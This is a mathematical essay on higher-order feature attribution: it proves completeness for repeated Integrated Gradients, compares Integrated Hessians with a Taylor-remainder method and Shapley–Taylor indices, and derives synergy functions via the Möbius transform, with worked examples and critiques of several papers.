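We treat the IG attribution of feature $i$ as a function of the input, as in Integrated Hessians. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) uses $A_i$ for the operator that turns $f$ into this function, so $A_if = \mathrm{IG}_i$.

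The operator is linear, because differentiation and integration are. A $k$-th order score belongs to a sequence of $k$ features, possibly with repeats, and results from applying their operators in turn:

$$a_{i_1 i_2\cdots i_k}(x) = (A_{i_k}\cdots A_{i_2}A_{i_1}f)(x).$$

For $k=1$ these are the IG attributions, and for $k=2$ the entries of the IH matrix.

Now let $P = A_1 + \dots + A_n$. Completeness of IG means that $Pf = f - f(x')$, so all that $P$ does is subtract the function's value at the baseline. Applying $P$ again changes nothing, because $Pf$ is already zero at the baseline. Hence $P^2 = P$, and by repetition $P^k = P$. Multiplying out the $k$-th power gives one term for each sequence of features:

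$$f(x) - f(x') = (P^k f)(x) = \bigl((A_1+\dots+A_n)^k f\bigr)(x) = \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_k} a_{i_1\cdots i_k}(x).$$

This is total completeness at order $k$. The proof uses only the linearity and completeness of IG, so it also works for the Shapley value applied to itself $k$ times, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call Recursive Shapley.

Row completeness generalizes in the same way. Summing the scores over one of the $k$ positions in the sequence replaces one operator by $P$. If another operator acts before $P$, its output is zero at the baseline, so $P$ leaves it unchanged. If $P$ acts first, it subtracts a constant from $f$, which doesn't affect the next operator's output because constants have zero derivatives. Either way, the sum is a score of order $k-1$. Summing the third-order scores over one position therefore gives the IH matrix, whose rows sum to the IG attributions.

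Each application of IG lowers the order of derivatives guaranteed to be continuous by one. If all partial derivatives of $f$ up to order $k$ are continuous in a convex region around the baseline and the input, then $A_if$ has continuous derivatives up to order $k-1$. After $k-1$ applications, the result still has continuous first derivatives, which the $k$-th application requires. Networks with sigmoid, SoftPlus or GELU activations have continuous derivatives of every order, so the proof covers them for all $k$.

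The separate scores need the smoothness, not their sum. The function $Pf$ is exactly as smooth as $f$, but a single $A_if$ can be less smooth, and then the derivative that the next operator needs may not exist. For second order, Sarpong and Commey state a weaker condition, that the second derivatives exist along the path and are integrable. This is enough if the scores are defined by the integral formulas for IH, but it does not guarantee that the formulas agree with applying IG twice.

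### One integral at every order

Applying IG $k$ times seems to require $k$ nested integrals, but one is enough, as in the second-order case. Define $D_i g = (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial g/\partial x_i$. With $\Delta = x - x'$ as before, the factor in front of the derivative at the point $x' + t\Delta$ is $t\Delta_i$, so

$$(A_i g)(x) = \int_0^1 (D_i g)(x'+t\Delta)\,\frac{dt}{t}.$$

It makes no difference whether we first apply $D_i$ and then move the input toward the baseline, or do the two in the opposite order. We can therefore do all the differentiation first and merge the integrals afterwards:

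$$a_{i_1\cdots i_k}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{(-\ln u)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}\,(D_{i_1}\cdots D_{i_k}f)(x'+u\Delta)\,\frac{du}{u}.$$

The logarithmic factor is the probability density of the product of $k$ independent random numbers uniform between 0 and 1. With 100 points per integral, the single integral uses 100 points instead of the million combinations of points that three nested integrals involve.

As at second order, the order of the indices does not matter, and a repeated index brings in lower derivatives through the product rule. For a feature that appears three times, the rule gives

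$$D_1D_1D_1f = \Delta_1f_1 + 3\Delta_1^2f_{11} + \Delta_1^3f_{111}.$$

For three different features only the third derivative remains, and the score is

$$a_{123} = \Delta_1\Delta_2\Delta_3\int_0^1\tfrac12(u\ln u)^2\,f_{123}(x'+u\Delta)\,du.$$

The weight peaks at $u = 1/e$, as it does for pairs, but the weight on first derivatives moves toward the baseline as the order rises. At third order, half of it lies in the first 7% of the path, compared with 19% at second order. The main effects of a high-order method therefore depend heavily on how the model behaves near the baseline.

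### The monomial rule as random draws

The operator proof establishes the total but reveals little about how the scores divide it. For that, monomials are the natural starting point. IG gives feature $i$ the share $m_i/|m|$ of a monomial $x^m$, a rule that *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) also derives. Since the share is a constant times the same monomial, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn can apply the rule $k$ times in their 2023 paper. With a zero baseline,

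$$a_{i_1\cdots i_k} = \frac{m_{i_1}m_{i_2}\cdots m_{i_k}}{|m|^k}\,x^m.$$

The fraction is the probability of drawing exactly the sequence $i_1,\dots,i_k$ in $k$ independent draws, where each draw picks feature $i$ with probability $m_i/|m|$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn score sets instead of sequences. Their $k$-th order Integrated Hessian for a set $T$ adds up the scores of all sequences of length $k$ that contain every feature in $T$ and no others. For $T = \{1,2\}$ and $k = 3$, there are six such sequences: 112, 121, 211, 122, 212 and 221. The set's share of a monomial is the probability that $k$ draws produce exactly the features in $T$.

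Total completeness for monomials follows because every run of $k$ draws produces some set of features, so the probabilities of all the sets add up to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove the same fact with the multinomial theorem, which expands $(m_1+\dots+m_n)^k$ into one term for each combination of exponents. Grouping the terms by the features they contain gives the numerators of all the shares. These numerators add up to $|m|^k$, which cancels the denominator.

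For $x_1x_2$, each draw is a fair coin toss. The pair misses out only if all $k$ tosses agree, which has probability $2\cdot 2^{-k}$, so the pair's share is $1 - 2^{1-k}$. This is half at second order, three quarters at third and seven eighths at fourth. The rest leaks into the two main effects, although neither feature has any effect without the other. For the XOR polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the scores are:

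| Order | Each main effect | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | −3/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 7/8 | −7/4 | 0 |
| 10 | 511/512 | −511/256 | 0 |

As the order increases, the scores approach the coefficients $1$, $1$ and $-2$. The same happens for any polynomial, because with enough draws every feature in a monomial appears, and the whole monomial is attributed to its full set of features. Completeness holds in every row of the table, so it does not measure how much has leaked.

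For $x_1x_2x_3$ at third order there are 27 equally likely sequences. Six contain all three features, 18 contain exactly two, and three repeat a single feature. The triple therefore gets $6/27$ of the product, the three pairs together get $18/27$ and the single features get $3/27$. Even at the first order that can score a triple at all, less than a quarter of this three-way interaction goes to the triple. Its share at order $k$ is

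$$1 - 3\left(\tfrac23\right)^k + 3\left(\tfrac13\right)^k,$$

which first passes one half at order 5 and 90% at order 9.

Unequal exponents slow the process. In $x_1^{100}x_2$, each draw picks $x_2$ with probability $1/101$, so the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ gets about 2% of the monomial at second order. Its share first exceeds half after 70 applications of IG.

### From polynomials to analytic functions

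Because the scores are linear, total completeness for monomials extends to all polynomials. To go further, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the continuity condition, which requires that the scores of the Taylor polynomials of $f$ around the baseline converge to the scores of $f$ as the degree grows. They argue that IG satisfies the condition for every analytic function:

1. The first derivatives of the Taylor polynomials converge uniformly to those of $f$, so the integrals that define IG converge too.
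2. IG multiplies each Taylor coefficient by $m_i/|m|$ and changes nothing else. It therefore turns the Taylor polynomials of $f$ into the Taylor polynomials of $A_if$, and the first step applies again, as often as needed.
3. For each Taylor polynomial $T$, the $k$-th order scores sum to $T(x) - T(x')$. In the limit, the scores of $f$ sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

The first step requires the Taylor series of an analytic function to converge on the whole box of possible inputs, but analyticity guarantees convergence only in some neighborhood of the baseline. For example, $f(x) = 1/(1+x^2)$ is analytic everywhere on the real line. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output changes by $1/5 - 1 = -0.8$, and IG assigns all of this change to the single feature. But the series $1 - x^2 + x^4 - \dots$ diverges at 2, and the attributions of successive Taylor polynomials are $0, -4, 12, -52, \dots$. IG therefore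 violates the continuity condition on this function.

Ordinary networks have the same problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn name the sigmoid among the activations that make a network analytic, but the Taylor series of the sigmoid around zero converges only for arguments between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. For a single sigmoid neuron whose argument goes from 0 at the baseline to 4 at the input, the series diverges at the input. The range of convergence is even narrower for SoftPlus when it closely approximates ReLU. With the sharpness parameter $\beta = 10$, which Janizek and colleagues use to illustrate smoothing, the series around zero converges only for arguments between about $-0.31$ and $0.31$.

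The simplest repair is to restrict the claim to functions whose Taylor series around the baseline converges on the whole box. For completeness, a better repair avoids this restriction. As the input moves along the straight line toward the baseline, the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output is an analytic function of the input's position on the line. Close to the baseline the Taylor series converges, so the argument above is valid and the difference is zero. By the identity theorem, an analytic function that is zero on part of an interval is zero on all of it, so total completeness also holds at the original input.

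The gap also affects Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's 2025 uniqueness result, which characterizes IG by its rule for monomials, because it uses the same continuity condition. The theorem is stated for all analytic functions, but no method could satisfy its conditions on $1/(1+x^2)$. It becomes correct if the continuity condition applies only where the Taylor series converges and the attributions must also vary analytically with the input. The identity theorem then extends the agreement with IG from inputs near the baseline to all others.

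### Which functions each proof covers

Even after the repair, the Taylor proof covers fewer functions than the operator proof. Every analytic function has continuous derivatives of all orders, so the operator proof applies to it without a convergence argument. The operator proof also covers some functions that are not analytic, such as $e^{-1/x^2}$ with the value 0 at $x=0$. This function has continuous derivatives of every order, and they are all zero at $x=0$. With a zero baseline, every Taylor polynomial and its scores are therefore zero, although the function equals $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ at $x = 1$. The Taylor proof does not apply here, but the operator proof still gives the correct total at every order.

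For a fixed order $k$, the operator proof does not require infinitely many derivatives. For example, a function with only three continuous derivatives has complete third-order scores. The operator proof is the better choice for readers who only want to know whether the scores add up.

The Taylor argument is useful because it describes the individual scores. Its rule for monomials distinguishes IG from the Shapley value, whereas $P^k = P$ holds for both. For $x_1^2x_2$ at third order, IG draws $x_1$ with probability $2/3$ and gives $8/27$ of the term to $x_1$ alone. The repeated Shapley value ignores exponents, so it draws each feature with probability $1/2$ and gives $1/8$ of the term to $x_1$ alone.

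### Scores for sequences and scores for sets

Butler and colleagues present their theory as a generalization of Integrated Hessians, which stops at pairs. The conference version of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper, *A Unifying Framework to the Analysis of Interaction Methods using Synergy Functions* (2023), had already extended the approach to order $k$, but Butler and colleagues do not cite it. Their contribution is to keep the score of every sequence, relate the scores to graphs, and compute third-order scores for a trained model.

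The scores of order $L$ form a tensor, an array with $L$ indices. A first-order tensor is a list, a second-order tensor is a matrix, and a third-order tensor is a cube of numbers. Summing over any one index produces the tensor of the next lower order. Completeness follows from this property, which is called marginalization. The second-order scores also define a graph, with a node for each feature and an edge for each pair with a nonzero score. Each node's IG attribution is the sum of the scores on its edges, including a loop from the node to itself for the main effect.

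From third order on, keeping the sequences separate preserves information that the set scores of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn lose. Compare two functions at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline:

$$f = x_1^2x_2, \qquad g = x_1x_2^2 + \tfrac{7}{27}x_1 - \tfrac{7}{27}x_2.$$

At third order, $f$ and $g$ both have set scores of $8/27$ for $x_1$, $1/27$ for $x_2$ and $18/27$ for the pair, but their IG attributions are $(18/27, 9/27)$ and $(16/27, 11/27)$ respectively. The pair's score combines sequences such as 112, in which $x_1$ appears twice, with sequences such as 122, in which it appears once. Recovering the attribution of $x_1$ requires knowing how much of the score comes from each kind of sequence. So third-order set scores, though totally complete, do not determine the IG attributions. Second-order set scores do, because the pair's score consists of two equal halves, one for each feature.

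This qualifies Butler and colleagues' suggestion to draw third-order scores by adding $a_{112}$ and $a_{122}$ and placing the sum on the edge between the two features, since the difference between the two scores is hard to interpret. They write that sums over adjacent elements still reproduce the lower-order explanations. This holds for second-order interactions, because $a_{12}$ equals the value on the edge plus the scores of all triples that contain both features. For main effects and IG attributions, $f$ and $g$ are counterexamples, since both have a combined edge value of $6/27$.

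### The Gaussian-process test

Butler and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with known interactions. They generated 500 samples of eight features, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The true function was the sum of $x_4$, $x_5$, $x_5x_6$, $x_6x_7x_8$ and $3x_1x_2x_3$. They added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each label. They fitted a Gaussian process, a regression method that produces a smooth function from the data, and computed its attributions using 100 points to approximate each integral.

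Butler and colleagues obtained the first-order attributions in three ways: from the ordinary IG formula, by summing the rows of the second-order matrix computed from the Hessian formulas, and by summing the rows of that matrix computed by applying the IG operator twice. They report that the three sets of attributions were approximately the same, and show this in a figure without giving error values. The second-order and third-order scores both matched the interactions in the true function.

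The three calculations should agree because marginalization is a theorem, so their agreement mainly checks the code and the numerical integration. Butler and colleagues approximated each integral by the right-hand rule, which evaluates the integrand at the end of each small step. For a product of three features with a zero baseline, this rule with 100 points overestimates the IG total by 1.5%. Applying it three times increases the error to 4.6%, so totals described as "approximately" equal could differ noticeably at third order. The recovery of the true interactions is better evidence that the scores are useful, but the function was a short polynomial and the Gaussian process had plenty of data to fit it.

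A second experiment used 416 house sales in Taipei with six features, including house age, distance to the nearest metro station and number of nearby convenience stores. Butler and colleagues fitted a generalized linear model with quadratic inputs and compared three randomly chosen houses. The first-order attributions differed between the houses, but the graphs of second-order scores looked similar. In these graphs, distance to the metro, number of stores and latitude appeared to act jointly. The true interactions are not known, so the scores cannot be checked against them, and Butler and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

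### The number of scores

With $n$ features there are $n^k$ sequences of length $k$, so the eight features in the simulation have 8 first-order scores, 64 second-order scores and 512 third-order scores. Because the order of the indices does not matter, only $\binom{n+k-1}{k}$ of the scores can differ, which leaves 120 of the 512. Grouping them by sets reduces the number to 92 but loses the IG attributions.

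These savings do not change the rate of growth much. For a fixed order and many features, symmetry divides the count by roughly $k!$, which is 6 at third order. A 100-by-100-pixel image has a trillion third-order scores, about 167 billion of them distinct. Raising the order to reduce leakage is practical only when the model has few features or another method has already selected a small group of them.

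## Why completeness does not single out one second-order method

Integrated Hessians (IH) satisfies both total and row completeness, but so do infinitely many other second-order methods. One of them follows directly from Taylor's theorem. It uses derivatives along the same straight line as IH, and its rows sum to the same IG attributions, but for the function $x_1x_2$ it gives the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ twice the score that IH does.

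### A rival from Taylor's theorem

As before, let $h(t) = f(x' + t\Delta)$, and suppose that $f$ has continuous second derivatives. Taylor's theorem with integral remainder splits the change in output into the slope at the start and the effect of later changes in slope:

$$h(1) - h(0) = h'(0) + \int_0^1 (1-t)\,h''(t)\,dt.$$

The weight is $1-t$ because a change in slope at time $t$ affects the output only over the remaining $1-t$ of the path.

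By the chain rule, $h'(0) = \sum_i \Delta_i f_i(x')$ and $h'' = \sum_{i,j}\Delta_i\Delta_j f_{ij}$. We put the terms of the first sum on the diagonal of a matrix and leave each term of the second sum with its own pair of features:

$$R_{ij} = \Delta_i\Delta_j\int_0^1 (1-t)\,f_{ij}(x'+t\Delta)\,dt \qquad (i\neq j),$$

$$R_{ii} = \Delta_i f_i(x') + \Delta_i^2\int_0^1(1-t)\,f_{ii}(x'+t\Delta)\,dt.$$

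Call this the Taylor-remainder method. Total completeness is immediate, since the scores are the terms of an expansion of $f(x) - f(x')$. For row completeness, note that $\sum_j\Delta_j f_{ij}$ is the derivative of $f_i$ along the line, so

$$\sum_j R_{ij} = \Delta_i f_i(x') + \Delta_i\int_0^1(1-t)\,\frac{d}{dt}f_i(x'+t\Delta)\,dt.$$

Integration by parts turns the last integral into $-f_i(x') + \int_0^1 f_i(x'+t\Delta)\,dt$. The two terms at the baseline cancel, which leaves $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$.

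The method also satisfies the other axioms that Janizek and colleagues list for IH. It is linear in $f$, depends only on the function the network computes, and gives $R_{ij} = R_{ji}$. If feature $i$ stays at its baseline value, every score in its row is zero because each contains the factor $\Delta_i$. Self completeness follows from row completeness, and symmetry preservation holds under the same restriction as for IH.

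### The two methods on the same functions

For the function $x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline and the input $(1,1)$, the mixed derivative is 1 and every other term is zero. The two off-diagonal scores are therefore $\int_0^1(1-t)\,dt = 1/2$ each, so the pair receives the whole product, whereas Integrated Hessians (IH) gives it half.

For the first running example, $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, the only nonzero first derivative at the baseline is $f_1 = 1$, and both $f_{12}$ and $f_{22}$ equal $2t$ on the line. Since $\int_0^1(1-t)\,2t\,dt = 1/3$,

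$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/3\\ 1/3 & 1/3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 10/9 & 2/9\\ 2/9 & 4/9\end{pmatrix}.$$

In both matrices, the first row sums to $4/3$ and the second to $2/3$. The table also includes the XOR polynomial and combines the two off-diagonal entries into one score for the pair.

| Function at $(1,1)$ | IH main effects | IH pair | Taylor main effects | Taylor pair | Total |
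|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ | 10/9, 4/9 | 4/9 | 1, 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 | 1, 1 | −2 | 0 |

On XOR, the Taylor-remainder method recovers the coefficients $1$, $1$ and $-2$ at second order, while repeated IG only approaches them as the order grows. But the Taylor-remainder method does not prevent leakage in general. In the middle row, it gives $x_2$ a main effect of $1/3$, although $x_2$ has no effect on its own.

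The rule for monomials explains the pattern. For a monomial $x^m$ of degree $|m| \geq 2$, the same integrals give

$$R_{ij} = \frac{m_im_j}{|m|(|m|-1)}\,x^m \quad (i\neq j), \qquad R_{ii} = \frac{m_i(m_i-1)}{|m|(|m|-1)}\,x^m,$$

while a single $x_i$ goes entirely to its own main effect. IH corresponds to two random draws from the factors of the monomial with replacement, and the Taylor-remainder method to two draws without replacement. The factors of $x_1x_2$ are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so two draws without replacement always produce the pair. In $x_1x_2^2$ the factor $x_2$ appears twice, and both draws can pick it.

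The off-diagonal scores of the two methods therefore differ by the factor $|m|/(|m|-1)$. The factor is 2 for a product of two features but only 1.01 for $x_1^{100}x_2$, where both methods give the pair about 2% of the monomial. Because the factor is the same for every product of two features, both methods identically rank the pairs in a sum of such products.

### Where the rival has appeared in print

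*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) applies the same expansion to models whose features are either present or absent. It first extends such a model to fractional inputs using a polynomial in which no feature has an exponent above 1. At order 2, the index gives each feature the derivative of this polynomial at the baseline, and each pair the integral of the polynomial's mixed derivative for that pair, weighted by $2(1-t)$. These are the Taylor-remainder scores, with the two off-diagonal entries added together. The version for all smooth models follows directly from Taylor's theorem.

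The general version is also the limit of the index for present-or-absent features when we divide each feature's change into smaller and smaller steps and add up the steps' scores by feature. The same division turns the Shapley value into IG. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, the pair gets the whole term when $x_2$ changes in one step, $5/6$ of it when $x_2$ changes in two equal steps, and $7/10$ of it when $x_2$ changes in ten. The limit is $2/3$, as in the Taylor-remainder matrix.

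The Shapley–Taylor index does relate interactions to attributions. Baniecki and colleagues proved that a feature's main effect plus half of each of its pair scores equals its Shapley value. Row completeness of the Taylor-remainder method gives a second proof, because IG applied to the extended polynomial yields the Shapley values of the original model. This contradicts Janizek and colleagues, who wrote that their own method, IH, relates interactions to attributions and the index does not.

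*Faith-Shap* (2022), which proposes a competing index, calls the lower-order scores in this expansion "impoverished" because they leave out larger groups that contain the same features. In $x_1x_2x_3$, for example, every main effect is zero and the pairs share the whole product. This is a defect if a main effect should summarize everything a feature takes part in, but an advantage if it should describe the feature alone, and completeness is compatible with both views.

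### How much freedom completeness leaves

Row completeness puts no constraint on the interactions themselves. We can choose the off-diagonal scores however we like, subject to $\Gamma_{ij} = \Gamma_{ji}$, and then define each main effect as what remains:

$$\Gamma_{ii} = \mathrm{IG}_i(x) - \sum_{j\neq i}\Gamma_{ij}.$$

Each row now sums to the IG attribution of its feature, and the whole matrix sums to $f(x) - f(x')$. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the same construction, with Shapley values in place of IG, to make the Shapley Interaction Index complete. A model with $n$ features has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so completeness leaves $n(n-1)/2$ numbers free.

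The simplest choice is to set every interaction to zero, which leaves a diagonal matrix of IG attributions. This matrix is useless for describing interactions, but it satisfies every axiom that Janizek and colleagues list. None of those axioms requires a method to report an interaction where one exists.

Even the sign of an interaction is open. Expanding $h$ around the input instead of the baseline gives

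$$h(1) - h(0) = h'(1) - \int_0^1 t\,h''(t)\,dt.$$

If we distribute these terms as before, the result is again a complete, linear and symmetric method with the same row sums. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ its matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1/2\\ -1/2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pair now scores $-1$, compared with $1/2$ under IH and $1$ under the expansion around the baseline. The negative score makes sense because removing either feature from the input eliminates the entire output, and removing both eliminates no more, so the two losses overlap. The score around the baseline is positive because the features change the output only when both are added.

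Completeness leaves much less freedom when attributing to single features along a fixed line. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) puts a weight $g(t)$ inside the IG integral and finds that the total misses $f(x) - f(x')$ by $\int_0^1(1-g(t))\,h'(t)\,dt$. Only $g = 1$ makes this vanish for every model. Other weights can work for a particular model, contrary to the paper's stated condition. For example, $f = x$ at the input 1 with $g(t) = 2t$ has the right total. At second order, completeness can still hold with a different weight on the second derivatives, as long as the first-derivative terms on the diagonal make up the difference.

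Completeness does constrain the scores when combined with other requirements. Suppose the scores must be symmetric, the rows must sum to IG, and no part of $x_1x_2^2$ may leak into main effects. With both diagonal entries at zero, the first row requires $\Gamma_{12} = 1/3$ and the second requires $\Gamma_{21} = 2/3$, which contradicts symmetry, so a method can meet at most two of these requirements. IH and the Taylor-remainder method both allow leakage. Baniecki and colleagues work the first running example with another method, Sum of Powers, whose two off-diagonal entries are $1/3$ and $2/3$ before they are combined. It has no leakage here, and its rows also sum to IG. Their Theorem 1 covers both IH and Sum of Powers, so it is published proof that row completeness with respect to IG does not determine the scores.

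### What does fix a method

Completeness alone is too weak to determine the scores. By Theorem 3 in the 2023 paper by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, if an interaction method is linear and satisfies the continuity condition on Taylor polynomials, its scores for monomials centered at the baseline determine all its other scores, so only those monomial scores are left to choose.

A Taylor polynomial is a finite weighted sum of monomials, so linearity determines its scores from the scores of the monomials. By continuity, the scores of $f$ are then the limit of the scores of its Taylor polynomials. As before, the Taylor series must converge on the whole box of possible inputs.

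Completeness is not one of the assumptions, but it restricts the admissible rules for monomials. Total completeness requires the shares of each nonconstant monomial to sum to 1, and row completeness requires the shares in row $i$ to sum to $m_i/|m|$. For a monomial in two features, a symmetric matrix with these row sums still has one free number, the off-diagonal share, which is the interaction. For $x_1x_2$, each off-diagonal share is $1/4$ under IH, $1/2$ under the expansion around the baseline and $-1/2$ under the expansion around the input.

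Theorem 3 takes a method's rule as an input, so it characterizes the method without justifying the rule. With IG's monomial rule, the theorem characterizes IG. The same kind of result holds for the Taylor-remainder method with its own rule, and for the diagonal matrix with no interactions. Each method is unique given its rule, but none of these results is a reason to prefer one rule to another.

A reason to prefer one second-order method has to come from a requirement beyond completeness. Butler and colleagues define second-order attribution as applying a first-order method twice, by analogy with second derivatives. If the first-order method is IG, only IH fits this definition. The definition suits someone who wants to know how feature $j$ contributes to the attribution of feature $i$, but it is less suited to isolating joint effects because of the leakage. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn likewise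 conclude that the choice of method depends on the goal and context of the explanation.

### Two claims in a 2026 taxonomy

Sarpong and Commey make a stronger claim in their taxonomy. Their Result 5 presents IH as the unique second-order attribution consistent with the IG axioms "when applied to the gradient-of-IG operator", and cites Theorem 1 of Janizek and colleagues. That theorem, which is the same in the preprint and the final version, concerns numerical accuracy and does not address uniqueness. For a one-layer network with $d$ features and a SoftPlus activation of sharpness $\beta$, it bounds the number of points needed to approximate IH within an error $\varepsilon$ by a multiple of $d\beta^2/\varepsilon$.

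The claim is false if it means that the axioms of IG, extended to pairs of features, allow only IH, because the Taylor-remainder method also satisfies them. The qualification about the operator allows a weaker reading, in which the scores must come from applying an attribution method to the IG attributions, and that method must satisfy axioms that single out IG. IH is then the only possibility, but only because this reading assumes the nested construction, which completeness does not imply.

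Sarpong and Commey also describe the order-2 Shapley–Taylor index as an approximation of the IH integral that samples coalitions, meaning sets of present features. The product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ is a counterexample. Two features have only four coalitions, so the index can be computed exactly without sampling. The model's output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the index for the pair is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. The exact IH score for the pair is $1/2$, so more computation would not remove the difference.

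## Pure interactions: a complete sum over every set of features

Integrated Hessians (IH) and the Taylor-remainder method both divide a term such as $x_1x_2^2$ between the pair and the single features, and completeness does not determine how they divide it. A method that scores every set of features can instead give the whole term to $\{1,2\}$, the set of features that the term depends on. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show that every function splits into such terms in exactly one way.

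### The Möbius transform and the synergy function

As for the Shapley value, $v(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ switched from baseline to input. The Möbius transform turns these outputs into one number for each set:

$$\sigma_S(x) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

For the smallest sets, this gives

$$\sigma_\emptyset = f(x'), \qquad \sigma_{\{i\}} = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset), \qquad \sigma_{\{i,j\}} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

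In general, $\sigma_S$ is $v(S)$ minus the $\sigma$ values of all smaller sets inside $S$. Game theorists call these values Harsanyi dividends, after a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn let the input $x$ vary, which makes each $\sigma_S$ a function of $x$. This function is called the synergy function of $S$.

Two features require four outputs. For the two running examples at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, they are:

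| Function | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\sigma_{\{1\}}$ | $\sigma_{\{2\}}$ | $\sigma_{\{1,2\}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

In the first row, $x_2$ has no main effect, whereas IH gave it $4/9$ and the Taylor-remainder method $1/3$. In the second row, the synergies are the coefficients of XOR.

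The synergy function $\sigma_S$ of a non-empty set $S$ is zero whenever some feature $i$ in $S$ is at its baseline. In that case, each subset of $S$ that contains $i$ gives the same output as that subset without $i$, and the two outputs cancel because they enter the sum with opposite signs. So $\sigma_S$ is either zero everywhere or a pure interaction of $S$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that no other choice of pure interactions, one for each set, adds up to $f$.

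For a polynomial with a zero baseline, we can therefore find the synergies by grouping the monomials that contain the same features. This also works for the paper's example $a + bx_1^2 + c\sin x_2 + dx_1x_2^2$, whose synergies are its four terms. The definition needs no derivatives, so synergies can exist where IG attributions do not. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, IG attributions do not exist, but the synergies are $1$ for $x_1$, $1$ for $x_2$ and $-1$ for the pair.

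### Why the synergies add up

Add the synergies of all sets, including the empty one, and collect the terms that contain a given output $v(T)$. That output appears once for every set $S$ that contains $T$, with the sign $(-1)^{|S|-|T|}$. If $r$ features lie outside $T$, the coefficient of $v(T)$ is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r}\binom{r}{j}(-1)^j = (1-1)^r,$$

which is zero unless $r = 0$. Only the full set $N$ survives, so the synergies sum to $v(N) = f(x)$. Moving the empty set's term $f(x')$ to the other side gives total completeness:

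$$\sum_{S\neq\emptyset}\sigma_S(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The same argument applies to any set $U$, so the synergies of the subsets of $U$ sum to $v(U)$. This is much stronger than completeness at the input alone, because it gives $2^n$ equations for $2^n$ unknowns, one equation for each mixture of input and baseline values, and the equations have a single solution. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) state the equivalence between these equations and their solution as the inclusion–exclusion principle in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*.

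### The uniqueness theorem

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn arrive at the same solution from axioms. Their theorem concerns methods that score every set of features, for any function on the box of possible inputs, and it has four premises:

1. Completeness: the scores of the non-empty sets sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.
2. Null feature: a set that contains a feature on which $f$ does not depend scores zero.
3. Linearity of zero-valued functions: if $S$ scores zero under $g$, then adding $g$ to any function $f$ leaves the score of $S$ unchanged. This is weaker than ordinary linearity.
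4. The baseline test: if all features outside $S$ are at their baseline values and the output stays constant however the features in $S$ vary, then $S$ scores zero.

The synergy function is the only method that satisfies all four. To prove this, let $f_S$ be the function that first resets all features outside $S$ to the baseline and then applies $f$. The difference $f - f_S$ is zero whenever the features outside $S$ are at baseline, so the baseline test gives $S$ a score of zero for this difference. By the third premise, $S$ has the same score under $f$ as under $f_S$.

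The rest is induction on the size of $S$. Since $f_S$ does not depend on features outside $S$, the null feature axiom gives a score of zero to every set that contains such a feature. Completeness applied to $f_S$ then requires the scores of the nonempty subsets of $S$ to sum to $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$. For a single feature, the sum has one term, so the score is $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$. For a larger set, the induction has already fixed the scores of all smaller subsets, and subtracting them from the sum gives the score of $S$. The premises therefore determine the score of every nonempty set, while the score of the empty set is $f(x')$ by convention.

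None of the four premises is redundant. For two features, each method in the following table violates exactly one of them. The scores are for $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, where the output is 3 higher than at the zero baseline.

| Violated premise | Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Synergy function | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness | Every score is zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
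| Null feature | The pair gets the whole change | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Linearity of zero-valued functions | Move $\sigma_{\{1\}}\sigma_{\{2\}}\sigma_{\{1,2\}}$ from the pair to $x_1$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline test | Shapley value applied to itself | 5/4 | 5/4 | 1/2 |

Of the four premises, a critic is most likely to reject the baseline test. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend it by interpreting a feature at its baseline as absent. If the features in $S$ have no effect when everything else is absent, they do not interact among themselves. Under this test, $x_1$ gets no main effect in $x_1x_2$, although the output depends on it. That is right for a score that measures what a set adds beyond its subsets, which they call a marginal interaction. Someone who wants a feature's score to reflect its part in larger groups would reject the test but could keep the other three premises.

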